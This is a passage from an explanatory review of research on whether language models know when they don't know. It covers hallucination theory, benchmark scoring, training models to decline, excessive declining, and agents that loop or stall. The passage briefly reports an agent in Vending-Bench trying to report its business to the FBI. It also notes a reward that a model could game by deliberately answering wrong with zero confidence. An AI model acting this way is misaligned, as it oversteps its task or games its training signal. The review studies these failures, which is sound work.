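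The experiment gives good evidence that the researchers altered something that controls whether Gemma declines. It is less clear that this was Gemma's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The researchers measured high confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining, so the difference they added may partly represent a general readiness to answer. They attribute 67% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of declining, which is very close to the outcome they want to explain.

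Kumaran and colleagues also used probes to look for better information inside Gemma. Its activity just before it answered predicted both its answer probabilities and its stated confidence, which suggests that each captures only part of the information in the network. But a probe for whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of only 0.59, so this simple probe didn't find more accurate information about errors that Gemma was failing to use. The same activity also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, beyond what either measure of confidence could explain. They do not know what this extra information is.

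### Games that reveal confidence

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested 17 models using a version of the opt-out tests that psychologists use with animals. It did not rely on the models' stated confidence, because models have learned from so much human writing about introspection that they can produce convincing reports of it without introspecting.

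In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to an imaginary teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. Beforehand, the model is given the teammate's results on 50 similar questions. Suppose the model and the teammate can each answer half of the questions, and whether one can answer a question is unrelated to whether the other can. A model that always answers, or always delegates, scores 50%. A model that can tell perfectly which questions it can answer will answer those and delegate the rest. The teammate gets half of the delegated questions right, so the team scores 75%.

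Ackerman had already tested the models on all the questions, so he could check whether they kept the ones they could answer. However, a model could do this without any access to its own confidence, just by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For models whose probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

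What remained was weak but often real. Ackerman measured it with a partial correlation, which shows how closely two things go together after accounting for other factors, with a maximum of 1. The correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it in the game was at most about 0.3 for any model. Choosing to answer was more strongly correlated with the model's earlier answer probabilities, reaching nearly 0.5 in the best case. Newer models generally did better, but few showed the ability on all four sets of questions, which covered science and general facts in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

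Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the signal to make the team more accurate than its better member would have been alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short factual ones. In most cases, the model's choices about who should answer made the team do substantially worse than if the better member had answered every question.

Part of the problem was a bias towards or against delegating. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, and some models hesitated to delegate even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. It passed questions to a teammate who had got 5 out of 50 right, even while mentioning the answer it would have given. Ackerman suspects that the later stages of training give models these habits. Like the physicians' reluctance to seek help, they can leave a usable signal with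 little effect on the decision.

Models also relied on misleading clues. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at answering those. Such surface clues often predicted delegation as well as the models' confidence did, which seems to conflict with Kumaran's finding that confidence was by far the strongest influence. But the two studies used different controls. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got a question right when they shuffled the options, and summarised the wording with ten numbers that captured 23% of its variation. Ackerman also asked models how hard a question would be for people. A model could delegate based on what it expects people to find hard, which Kumaran's controls might miss.

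A model may also decline without assessing itself if its probability is spread so thinly over four answers that declining is more probable than any one of them. Ackerman tested this with a version of the game in which models first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. Several models were still more likely to answer the questions they had been confident about, but the effect was smaller. This suggests that competition between the options explains some, but not all, of the original result.

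### Knowing what one would say

A person may be sure that she knows a word without being able to say it, so knowing that one has an answer is a different ability from anticipating the answer itself. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests the second ability. A model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and is asked for a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would normally say and then avoid it.

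A model may change its answer only because the prompt changed. To control for this, Ackerman told models that their earlier response had been lost and asked them to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told in the game that they had been wrong than they did in this control, but even the best showed only about half of the possible improvement.

The models might also have done this by guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more erratically, so Ackerman checked for each. For instance, a model that knows its usual answer should tend to switch to its second choice, while one that picks implausible options should not. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks on both sets of questions. OpenAI's models had no such lead in the Delegate Game, so estimating whether one knows something and predicting what one would say appear to be separate abilities.

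### Separating monitoring from control

These experiments show why a single score for self-knowledge can mislead. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of 524 test items, tests monitoring and control separately. It adapts a method from psychology in which people answer a question and then decide whether to submit or withhold the answer. A system that has control but no monitoring withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate.

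In the second phase of Kumaran's study, GPT-4o declined to answer about 63% of the questions it had previously got wrong and 53% of those it had got right, assuming its underlying answers had not changed. These rates are fairly close, so although the model's confidence clearly affected its decisions, the decisions were only loosely related to its errors.

*MEDLEY-BENCH* tests how models revise their views on 130 ambiguous problems. Each model answers alone, reconsiders in private and then sees answers from other models that disagree. Across 35 models, larger members of a family were better at evaluating reasoning but not at control. Models score well by responding well to a challenge, whether or not they know the answer, so a high score doesn't show that a model would decline to answer when nobody challenges it.

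On short factual questions, several families of language models have some signal of their own ignorance, and it influences whether they decline to answer. But the signal is too weak, and the models use it too inconsistently, for a user to treat an answer as a sign that the model knows. Newer models may do better, since Ackerman's results improved from older models to newer ones, and companies have since replaced most of the models that Kumaran and Ackerman tested.

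It is also unclear how the findings apply to models that reason at length before answering. Kumaran and colleagues had most models choose an option immediately, so that the uncertainty came from recalling a fact. A model that works through a problem can make a mistake at any step and then build on it. In Ackerman's tests, models that reasoned first usually gave nearly all their probability to one final answer, even when it was wrong. For those models, any useful warning would have to come from the reasoning, before they settle on an answer.

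## Why language models guess, and how they are trained to decline

A language model may have a usable signal of its own ignorance and still answer, because two stages of its development work against declining. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant and judge their progress largely by test scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to plausible false statements, which they call hallucinations, even if every sentence in the collection is true, and that most tests then reward guessing.

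### How true text leads to false statements

Spelling follows patterns that a language model can learn, but an obscure person's birthday does not. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this difference to labelling photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to predict the pets' birthdays, because nothing in a photograph indicates the date.

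To prove that errors follow, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier has to decide whether a statement is valid or an error. Half of its test statements come from real text, which the proof assumes to be true, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes is then linked to its error rate as a classifier:

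writing error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

Here δ (delta) is the gap between the share of the model's own output that passes the cut-off and the share of real text that does. The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

1. It may accept a false statement. The test includes each false statement with a probability of 1 divided by twice the number of errors, but the model writes an accepted one with more than double that probability.
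2. It may reject a true statement. If δ is small, the model writes rejected statements about as often as they occur in real text. But it gives each one so little probability that the true ones can make up only a small part of this output, and the rest must be errors.

Suppose that text about the world mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the model's training sample covers only 500 of them. The model learns those 500 dates and, for everyone else, fits the text best by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates. This puts every statement about the other 500 people's birthdays just below the cut-off, so the classifier wrongly rejects the 500 true ones, which make up half of the real text and a quarter of the whole test. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and δ is zero, so the formula gives a writing error rate of at least 2 × 25% − 0.3%, or 49.7%. The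 actual rate is 49.9%, because the model guesses for half of the people and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" for the 500 people it never read about. But real text gives dates for them, so half of the model's output would be a sentence that doesn't appear in real text. This would raise δ to 50 points, and the formula would no longer require any errors. Pretraining discourages such answers because it penalises any mismatch with the text.

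Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of calibration, but it concerns how well a model imitates text. A model that declines whenever it doesn't know is badly calibrated in their sense, even if its confidence matches its accuracy.

They also link the error rate to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The link builds on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a bird-watcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, the method gives a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, a large number of one-off facts suggests that many other facts are missing from the training data.

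The word "about" is needed because the full formula includes a correction that shrinks as the data grow. Even with δ at zero, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 8% with a million training examples, and at least about 18% with 100 million.

Other errors occur because the model is a poor fit for the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. Language models process text in chunks such as "D" and "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D.

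### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline, but most tests don't reward declining. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for admitting uncertainty, but its scoring guide may still rate a passable answer with invented details above an admission of uncertainty.

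OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 incorrectly, and declined 1. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 incorrectly, and declined 52. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. The table rescores both models per 100 questions, with one point for each right answer and a deduction for each wrong one.

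| Deduction per wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |

The ranking reverses when the deduction for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. But with a deduction of one point, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. Only 46% of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were right, and with this deduction a model gains points overall only if more than 50% of its answers are right.

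The rescoring is a little unfair, because nobody had told either model about a penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore propose stating the scoring rule in every question, which they call an open rubric. A question might warn that a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. They want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, because developers give little attention to separate tests for hallucination.

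They illustrated the problem by adding a simple safeguard to four models from different companies. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The percentages below come from the models' scores with and without a one-point penalty, when the questions didn't mention scoring.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
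|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones in every case, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank all four models lower for using it. With open rubrics, the safeguard raised every model's score at all four penalties, including zero. When the penalty was zero, the models couldn't gain anything by declining, so they picked the better of their two answers instead.

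Stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was one point. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every time.

### Objections to the argument

The theory defines truth narrowly. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counted a statement as a fact only if it could occur in the model's training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 proof lets researchers choose which statements count as errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when the training text contains some.

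The link with one-off facts also does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Chatbots have often invented references, although real publications tend to appear in many places, such as authors' websites and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may be right, but their formula would then be little help in predicting how often chatbots invent references.

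The proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid it entirely by answering only from a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and declining everything else. OpenAI adds that a small model may be able to identify its limits more easily. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with some ability has to judge each case.

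The claim about tests is harder to verify. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores and that a leaderboard would discourage developers from adding a safeguard, but they did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare how often each one guessed. The large difference between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that a company can train a model to decline much more often while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

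Training may have a more direct effect than leaderboards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and developers adjust it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that this method rewards a model for right answers and so teaches it not to decline. If only right answers score, training encourages guessing even if no one publishes a ranking.

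Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because few people tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds in tests and still misjudge how sure a worried patient would want it to be before answering.

Vempala also warned against the most obvious change to pretraining, penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong next word. Researchers don't fully understand why the usual objective works so well, so changing it might make the model worse in other ways.

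### Teaching models to decline

Researchers have mostly changed the later stages of training instead. An early method, *R-Tuning* (2023), asked a model questions with known answers and sorted them by whether the model answered correctly. It then trained the model on examples that expressed certainty about the questions it got right and uncertainty about the rest. Developers have to sort the questions again for each model, because models differ in what they know.

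Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that also takes account of stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer at 80% confidence scores 1 − 0.04, or 0.96. A wrong answer scores −0.64 at 80% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average score is 0.20 when it states 100% confidence, 0.27 when it states 90%, and 0.36 when it states 60%.

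In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the first term, c, only the squared penalty would remain, and a model could get the highest possible reward every time by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues report that their reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

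Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether they know something. They put each factual question to the model twice, in separate conversations. In one it had to answer the question, and in the other it had to say whether it knew the answer. They gave these rewards:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
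|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

A model that claims ignorance gets one point whether or not its answer is right, so giving a wrong answer on purpose does not raise its score.

Ordinary methods can't easily train a model on how well its responses in two separate conversations match, so Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy. They made many copies of the model, altered each copy slightly at random, and scored them. They then shifted the original model towards the alterations that scored well, and repeated the process.

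Park and colleagues measured the result by applying the formula for d′ to the model's claims to know. A right answer that the model claimed to know counts as a hit, and a wrong one as a false alarm. A score of 0 means the claims carry no information, and they treat 1 as moderate. On general-knowledge questions, training raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 from 0.29 to 1.02. The share of questions it claimed to know but got wrong fell from 54% to 30% of those claims. Much larger commercial models scored between 0.68 and 0.95, although they answered far more questions correctly.

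The trained model might only have learned that familiar names usually go with right answers. To test this, Park and colleagues first taught models some made-up facts, then trained them on real trivia with the method above. The models got better at recognising which of the made-up facts they had learned, although the second stage of training included no questions about those facts. The gains also carried over to other sets of questions and other languages.

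The commercial models show why the rate of correct claims can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash's claims about whether it knew the answer matched its results 91% of the time, more often than the other models' claims did. But it answered 93% of the questions correctly and claimed to know 96% of them, so claims made at random at the same rate would have matched nearly as often. Its score of 0.68 was the lowest of the three commercial models.

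### When confidence tracks consistency

Better confidence scores don't show what a model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. They trained each of ten small open models to predict how well it would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and some topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, were kept out of training to test the predictions on them.

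For each question, they recorded the probability that the original model gave to every option. They defined accuracy as the probability of the correct option. A second measure, output consistency, describes how strongly the model favours one option over the others, whether or not it is correct:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log(number of options)

Here H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model favours no option and 1 if it always chooses the same one. The table shows how the two measures can differ on a question with four options.

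| Probabilities of the four options | Correct option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | First | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | Second | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | Any | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, the model would give the same wrong answer almost every time. A warning based on consistency would miss this error, because nothing inside the model distinguishes this row from the first.

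Before training, the models' written estimates of their own accuracy were almost useless. On the test topics, their correlation with true accuracy averaged 0.04. After training, the correlation averaged 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, because the researchers read the later estimates from the network's internal activity instead of asking for a written number.

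The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on some medical subjects and tested it on others. Its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was often highly confident on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

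On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues suspected this was because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so they tested each trained model on all the subjects. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions, but followed consistency more closely on science and medicine. When models were trained on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency more closely on every subject. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence tended to follow accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data.

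The models also learned to follow consistency more easily than accuracy. They began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. When the researchers read the signal halfway through the network, consistency was still detectable, but the ability to follow accuracy had largely disappeared.

Yax and colleagues compare following consistency to looking inward, since a model can check how strongly it favours an answer on any subject. Following accuracy is more like learning from past results. A model that has seen its results on many arithmetic questions can predict how it will do on similar ones, as an outside observer could, but those results don't help it with questions about ophthalmology.

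Consistency can still be a useful sign of accuracy on unfamiliar subjects, because a competent model usually favours right answers and the two often rise and fall together. This sign fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, like the people who confidently apply the wrong rule to compound interest. The safeguard that compares two answers has the same weakness, since it accepts a mistake that the model makes twice.

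The study used small models, compressed to save memory, and did not let them reason before answering. Larger models might learn more general signs of error. Training also left each model unable to answer questions, so anyone using this method would need to keep the original model.

### Questions without an answer

Sometimes a model should decline because the question has no answer. A user may leave out a necessary number or ask about an event that never happened. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by researchers at Meta, tested 20 language models on questions from 20 datasets, including such questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining.

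Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common. A likely reason is that the training questions nearly always have an answer. Suppose a model is asked how far a train travels in two hours but isn't given the train's speed. If it has always earned its reward by producing a number, it may assume a speed and calculate an answer. Carefully written instructions made the tested models decline more often but did not solve the problem.

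OpenAI's earlier *Introducing SimpleQA* seems to conflict with this. It reports that the company's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and suggests that they used the extra time to recognise what they didn't know. But every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the models only had to judge whether they knew it, while *AbstentionBench* also requires them to notice faults in the question. Reasoning might help models judge what they know but make them worse at noticing such faults. Training details also matter, because o4-mini declined 1% of SimpleQA questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, though both reason before answering.

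### Recent scores

AA-Omniscience, which takes away a point for each wrong answer, also reports a hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Live in the Future, a secondary source, lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The companies that make these models have all announced newer ones since.

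GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, gave wrong answers to about 37% and declined about 6%. The 86% is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly. A model that could answer 90% of questions correctly and guessed at the rest could have a hallucination rate of nearly 100% with errors on only 10% of questions. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, and users also need to know how often it lacks the answer.

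For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions were ones that members of the public might ask. Staff scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty, and timeliness included whether it recognised that its information might be out of date.

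Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the sensitive topics Full Fact included. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures as current, and several described rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact asked too few questions to give a general error rate, but the answers show how a chatbot can mislead people without inventing anything. A rule that was correct last year may be very familiar to the model, so a signal that detects unfamiliar names would not catch the mistake.

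The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared chatbots' answers about public services with official government information. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the chatbots rarely admitted that they didn't know and tried to answer every query. The institute itself says, more mildly, that chatbots do not always admit when they don't know unless someone configures them to. In one example, Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the right deadline. Asking would have been more useful than either answering or refusing.

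### The cost of declining too often

Kate Soule, a director of technical product management at IBM, points out that a model can avoid every hallucination by answering "I don't know" to everything. The practical question is how many right answers a user loses for each wrong one the model avoids.

In Park and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed not to know the answer to about 18% of the questions, but it got 82% of those right when it had to answer. If it had declined all of them, a user would have lost about 14.6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided only 3.2 wrong ones. Declining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true in a hospital but probably not for someone who wants help with a crossword.

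GPT-5 did much better with the safeguard that compares two answers. It lost 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones, so declining was worthwhile even if an error did only a quarter as much harm as a right answer did good. But the questions and methods were different, and Claude initially got only about 7% of the trivia questions wrong, which left few errors to remove. The difference therefore doesn't show that either model is better at detecting its own errors. When a model is nearly always right, the test for when to decline has to be very precise, or most of the answers it withholds will be right.

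Excessive caution is also harder for users to notice. A person who follows bad advice may eventually discover the mistake, but someone who gets "I don't know" rarely finds out that the model had the right answer. Developers can measure how often this happens by making the model answer every question in a separate test, as Park and colleagues did, then checking its answers to the questions it would have declined.

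## Detecting a stall and forecasting failure on long tasks

A chatbot answers a factual question in seconds, rightly or wrongly, but a program that works for hours can also stall. An observer can notice when a program halts, as the routine that rejected the X-ray file did, but may be unable to tell whether one that keeps running will finish in a minute or never.

### What the halting problem rules out

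The halting problem can seem to prove that computers can't recognise their own endless loops. The result goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, and the usual modern version of the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose someone has written a procedure called Halts. Given any program and any input, it always works out correctly whether the program would eventually stop.
2. Use Halts to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If it would stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If it would run forever, Contrary stops.
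3. Now give Contrary its own text. If Halts predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If Halts predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops.
4. Halts is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

This rules out any single procedure that correctly decides, for every program and every input, whether the run will end. A checker that sometimes outputs "can't tell" is still possible, and it could do so for Contrary while being right about many ordinary programs. Users also tend to care more about whether a job will finish within a set time, such as ten minutes, which a computer can always settle by running the job for that long.

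The argument doesn't show that people do any better. Consider a program that tests 3, 5, 7 and so on, and stops when it finds a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. (6 has this property, since 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but it is even.) Nobody knows whether any odd number has this property, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. A person who cancels a frozen job usually goes by a rule of thumb, such as how long the job normally takes, and a programmer can give a computer the same rule.

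### Time limits, repeated states and progress

A time limit is the simplest such rule. If 99% of a program's successful runs finish within 20 minutes, a 20-minute limit cuts off only 1% of them and stops every stalled run.

Developers sometimes leave the limit out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for this mistake in the code of agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The scanner flagged 74 possible endless loops in 6,549 projects, and manual checks confirmed 68 of them (92%). In one case, a program kept requesting a plan from a language model until it got a reply it could parse, with no limit on the number of attempts. These figures don't show how many loops the scanner missed. Turing's result implies that no scanner can catch every endless loop without ever raising a false alarm.

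A program can also check whether it has returned to an earlier state. If it reaches the same point in its code with the same contents in memory, and it uses no random numbers or new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, this check would catch every endless loop on a machine with limited memory, but the wait could be impractically long. Just 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

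Some programs have a measure of progress that guarantees they will finish. Suppose a program sorts ten names by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Each swap reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by one. Ten names form 45 pairs, so the program must finish after at most 45 swaps. Open-ended work rarely has such a measure. A programmer may work for an hour with 12 tests still failing, then find the one mistake that caused all the failures and bring the number to zero.

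### When further computation is not worth its cost

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a more general rule in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). A program should stop computing when the expected benefit of going on is less than the cost:

value of a computation = expected benefit of choosing after it − expected benefit of choosing now − cost of the time it takes

Suppose a program has to send a van by one of two routes. Route A takes 60 minutes. Route B takes either 50 or 80 minutes, with equal probability, so its average is 65. If the program chooses now, it should pick A. It could first work out the traffic on B while the van waits. Half the time it would find that B takes 50 minutes and save 10 by switching. Otherwise it would stay with A and save nothing. The calculation therefore saves 5 minutes on average. If the calculation takes 2 minutes, the net saving is 3 minutes, but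 if it takes 6, the program should send the van by A at once.

If B took either 62 or 68 minutes, the calculation would have no value, because the program would choose A either way. A computation has value only if it could change what the program does. This rule is useful for stalls because it ends the run when further steps are unlikely to improve the result, without anyone having to prove that the program would never have finished.

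The rule has practical weaknesses. Estimating the value of a computation also takes time. A program that evaluates computations one at a time may stop too soon, because two computations can be worth doing together even if neither would change the choice by itself.

Deciding whether to attempt a task also depends on a good forecast. If fixing a software bug is worth $20 and each attempt costs $5, an attempt is worth making only when its chance of success is above 25%. An agent with a 22% chance should decline, because it would lose 60 cents on average. If it mistakenly believes its chance is 77%, it will expect to gain $10.40 and go ahead.

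### Agents that repeat themselves

Vending-Bench, a test that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, became a well-known example of how agents can fail on long tasks. Language models ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the business as closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. The agents rarely recovered from such episodes. Newer models still get stuck, but in simpler ways.

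*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured one of these, looping. An agent counts as looping if it repeats an earlier tool call with the same details and gets the same result, so that the step adds no information. On a set of puzzles called CodeGym, an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs when it had its full history and in 57% when its history was summarised. Agents on long tasks often have to summarise their history because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

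Forgetting explains part of the increase. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the agent's latest tool call from each of 300 histories, the agent repeated the call 49% of the time, compared with 3% when the record was left in. But forgetting can't explain all of it, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries the agent repeated a call that its context still contained word for word.

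Larger models also loop, and they fail more often when they do. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of its runs with loops and 12% of those without. This doesn't prove that loops cause failure, since a struggling agent has more chances to repeat itself. Chen and colleagues trained agents to prefer the action that had eventually got them out of a loop over the one that had kept them in it. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops fell to 6%, and its average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5. But its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so it mostly just failed in fewer steps. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, which suggests that loops had kept it from completing some tasks it could do.

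Ordinary software can easily catch exact repetition. The coding agent OpenHands counts as stuck when the same action gets the same result four times in a row. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes two agents with a similar safeguard, which ends the run if the agent repeats an action more than three times and what it observes doesn't change. These detectors miss an agent that rewords the same useless search each time, and they may interrupt one that is sensibly checking whether a download has finished.

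Catching a loop doesn't give the agent a better plan, either. Chen and colleagues blocked repeated calls and gave the agent its earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

Some agents notice that they are going round in circles and carry on. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, had models play a game in which the player gets from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Each prompt listed the pages that the model had already visited, and it had 30 steps to reach the target. In the hard games, the shortest route took seven or eight. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hard games and won only 10% of those, while it won every hard game in which it did not revisit a page. (The matching figures for Claude Opus 4.5 can't all be right: loops in 92% of games, with 1% of those won, would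 not allow its overall success rate of 18%.)

Ziomek and colleagues also read each model's reasoning in 18 games. In nearly all the games with loops, the reasoning included a remark that the model had returned to a page it had already seen. Many models then kept switching between neighbouring pages until they ran out of steps. Going back to an earlier page can be a sensible way to recover from a bad choice, but these models detected the repetition and still made the same choices again.

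Clear feedback from outside doesn't always stop a model from repeating its mistakes. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and in 13 of them the model kept trying invalid actions despite feedback that they didn't work. *TIDE* (2026) links such loops to overconfidence. An agent that expects its next attempt to succeed has a reason to try again.

### Knowing when to give up

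An agent may also face a task that is impossible with its tools. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often persist with such tasks, and that persisting until failure used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early.

A budget stops the run but doesn't help the agent judge how the run is going. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searched a source that kept failing, and they rarely stopped because they had judged the results useless. With a stated budget of eight actions, they typically answered at the eighth. When the budget was doubled, they answered at the sixteenth, made roughly twice as many calls to the failing source and were no more successful. Permission to answer without evidence made one small model stop earlier, but it did so whether or not the evidence was good.

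An external rule that acts on the agent's own forecast works better. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ends a run as soon as the agent predicts that it can't succeed. The rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that agents would have spent on failed runs, and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but wrongly gave up more often than Claude Opus (6.6% compared with 2.2%). A user with many low-value tasks might welcome the savings, while one with a few valuable tasks might prefer to let the agent continue. Like the language models whose stated confidence worked better under an external threshold, these agents had useful information that they did not act on by themselves.

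### Agents that stop too early

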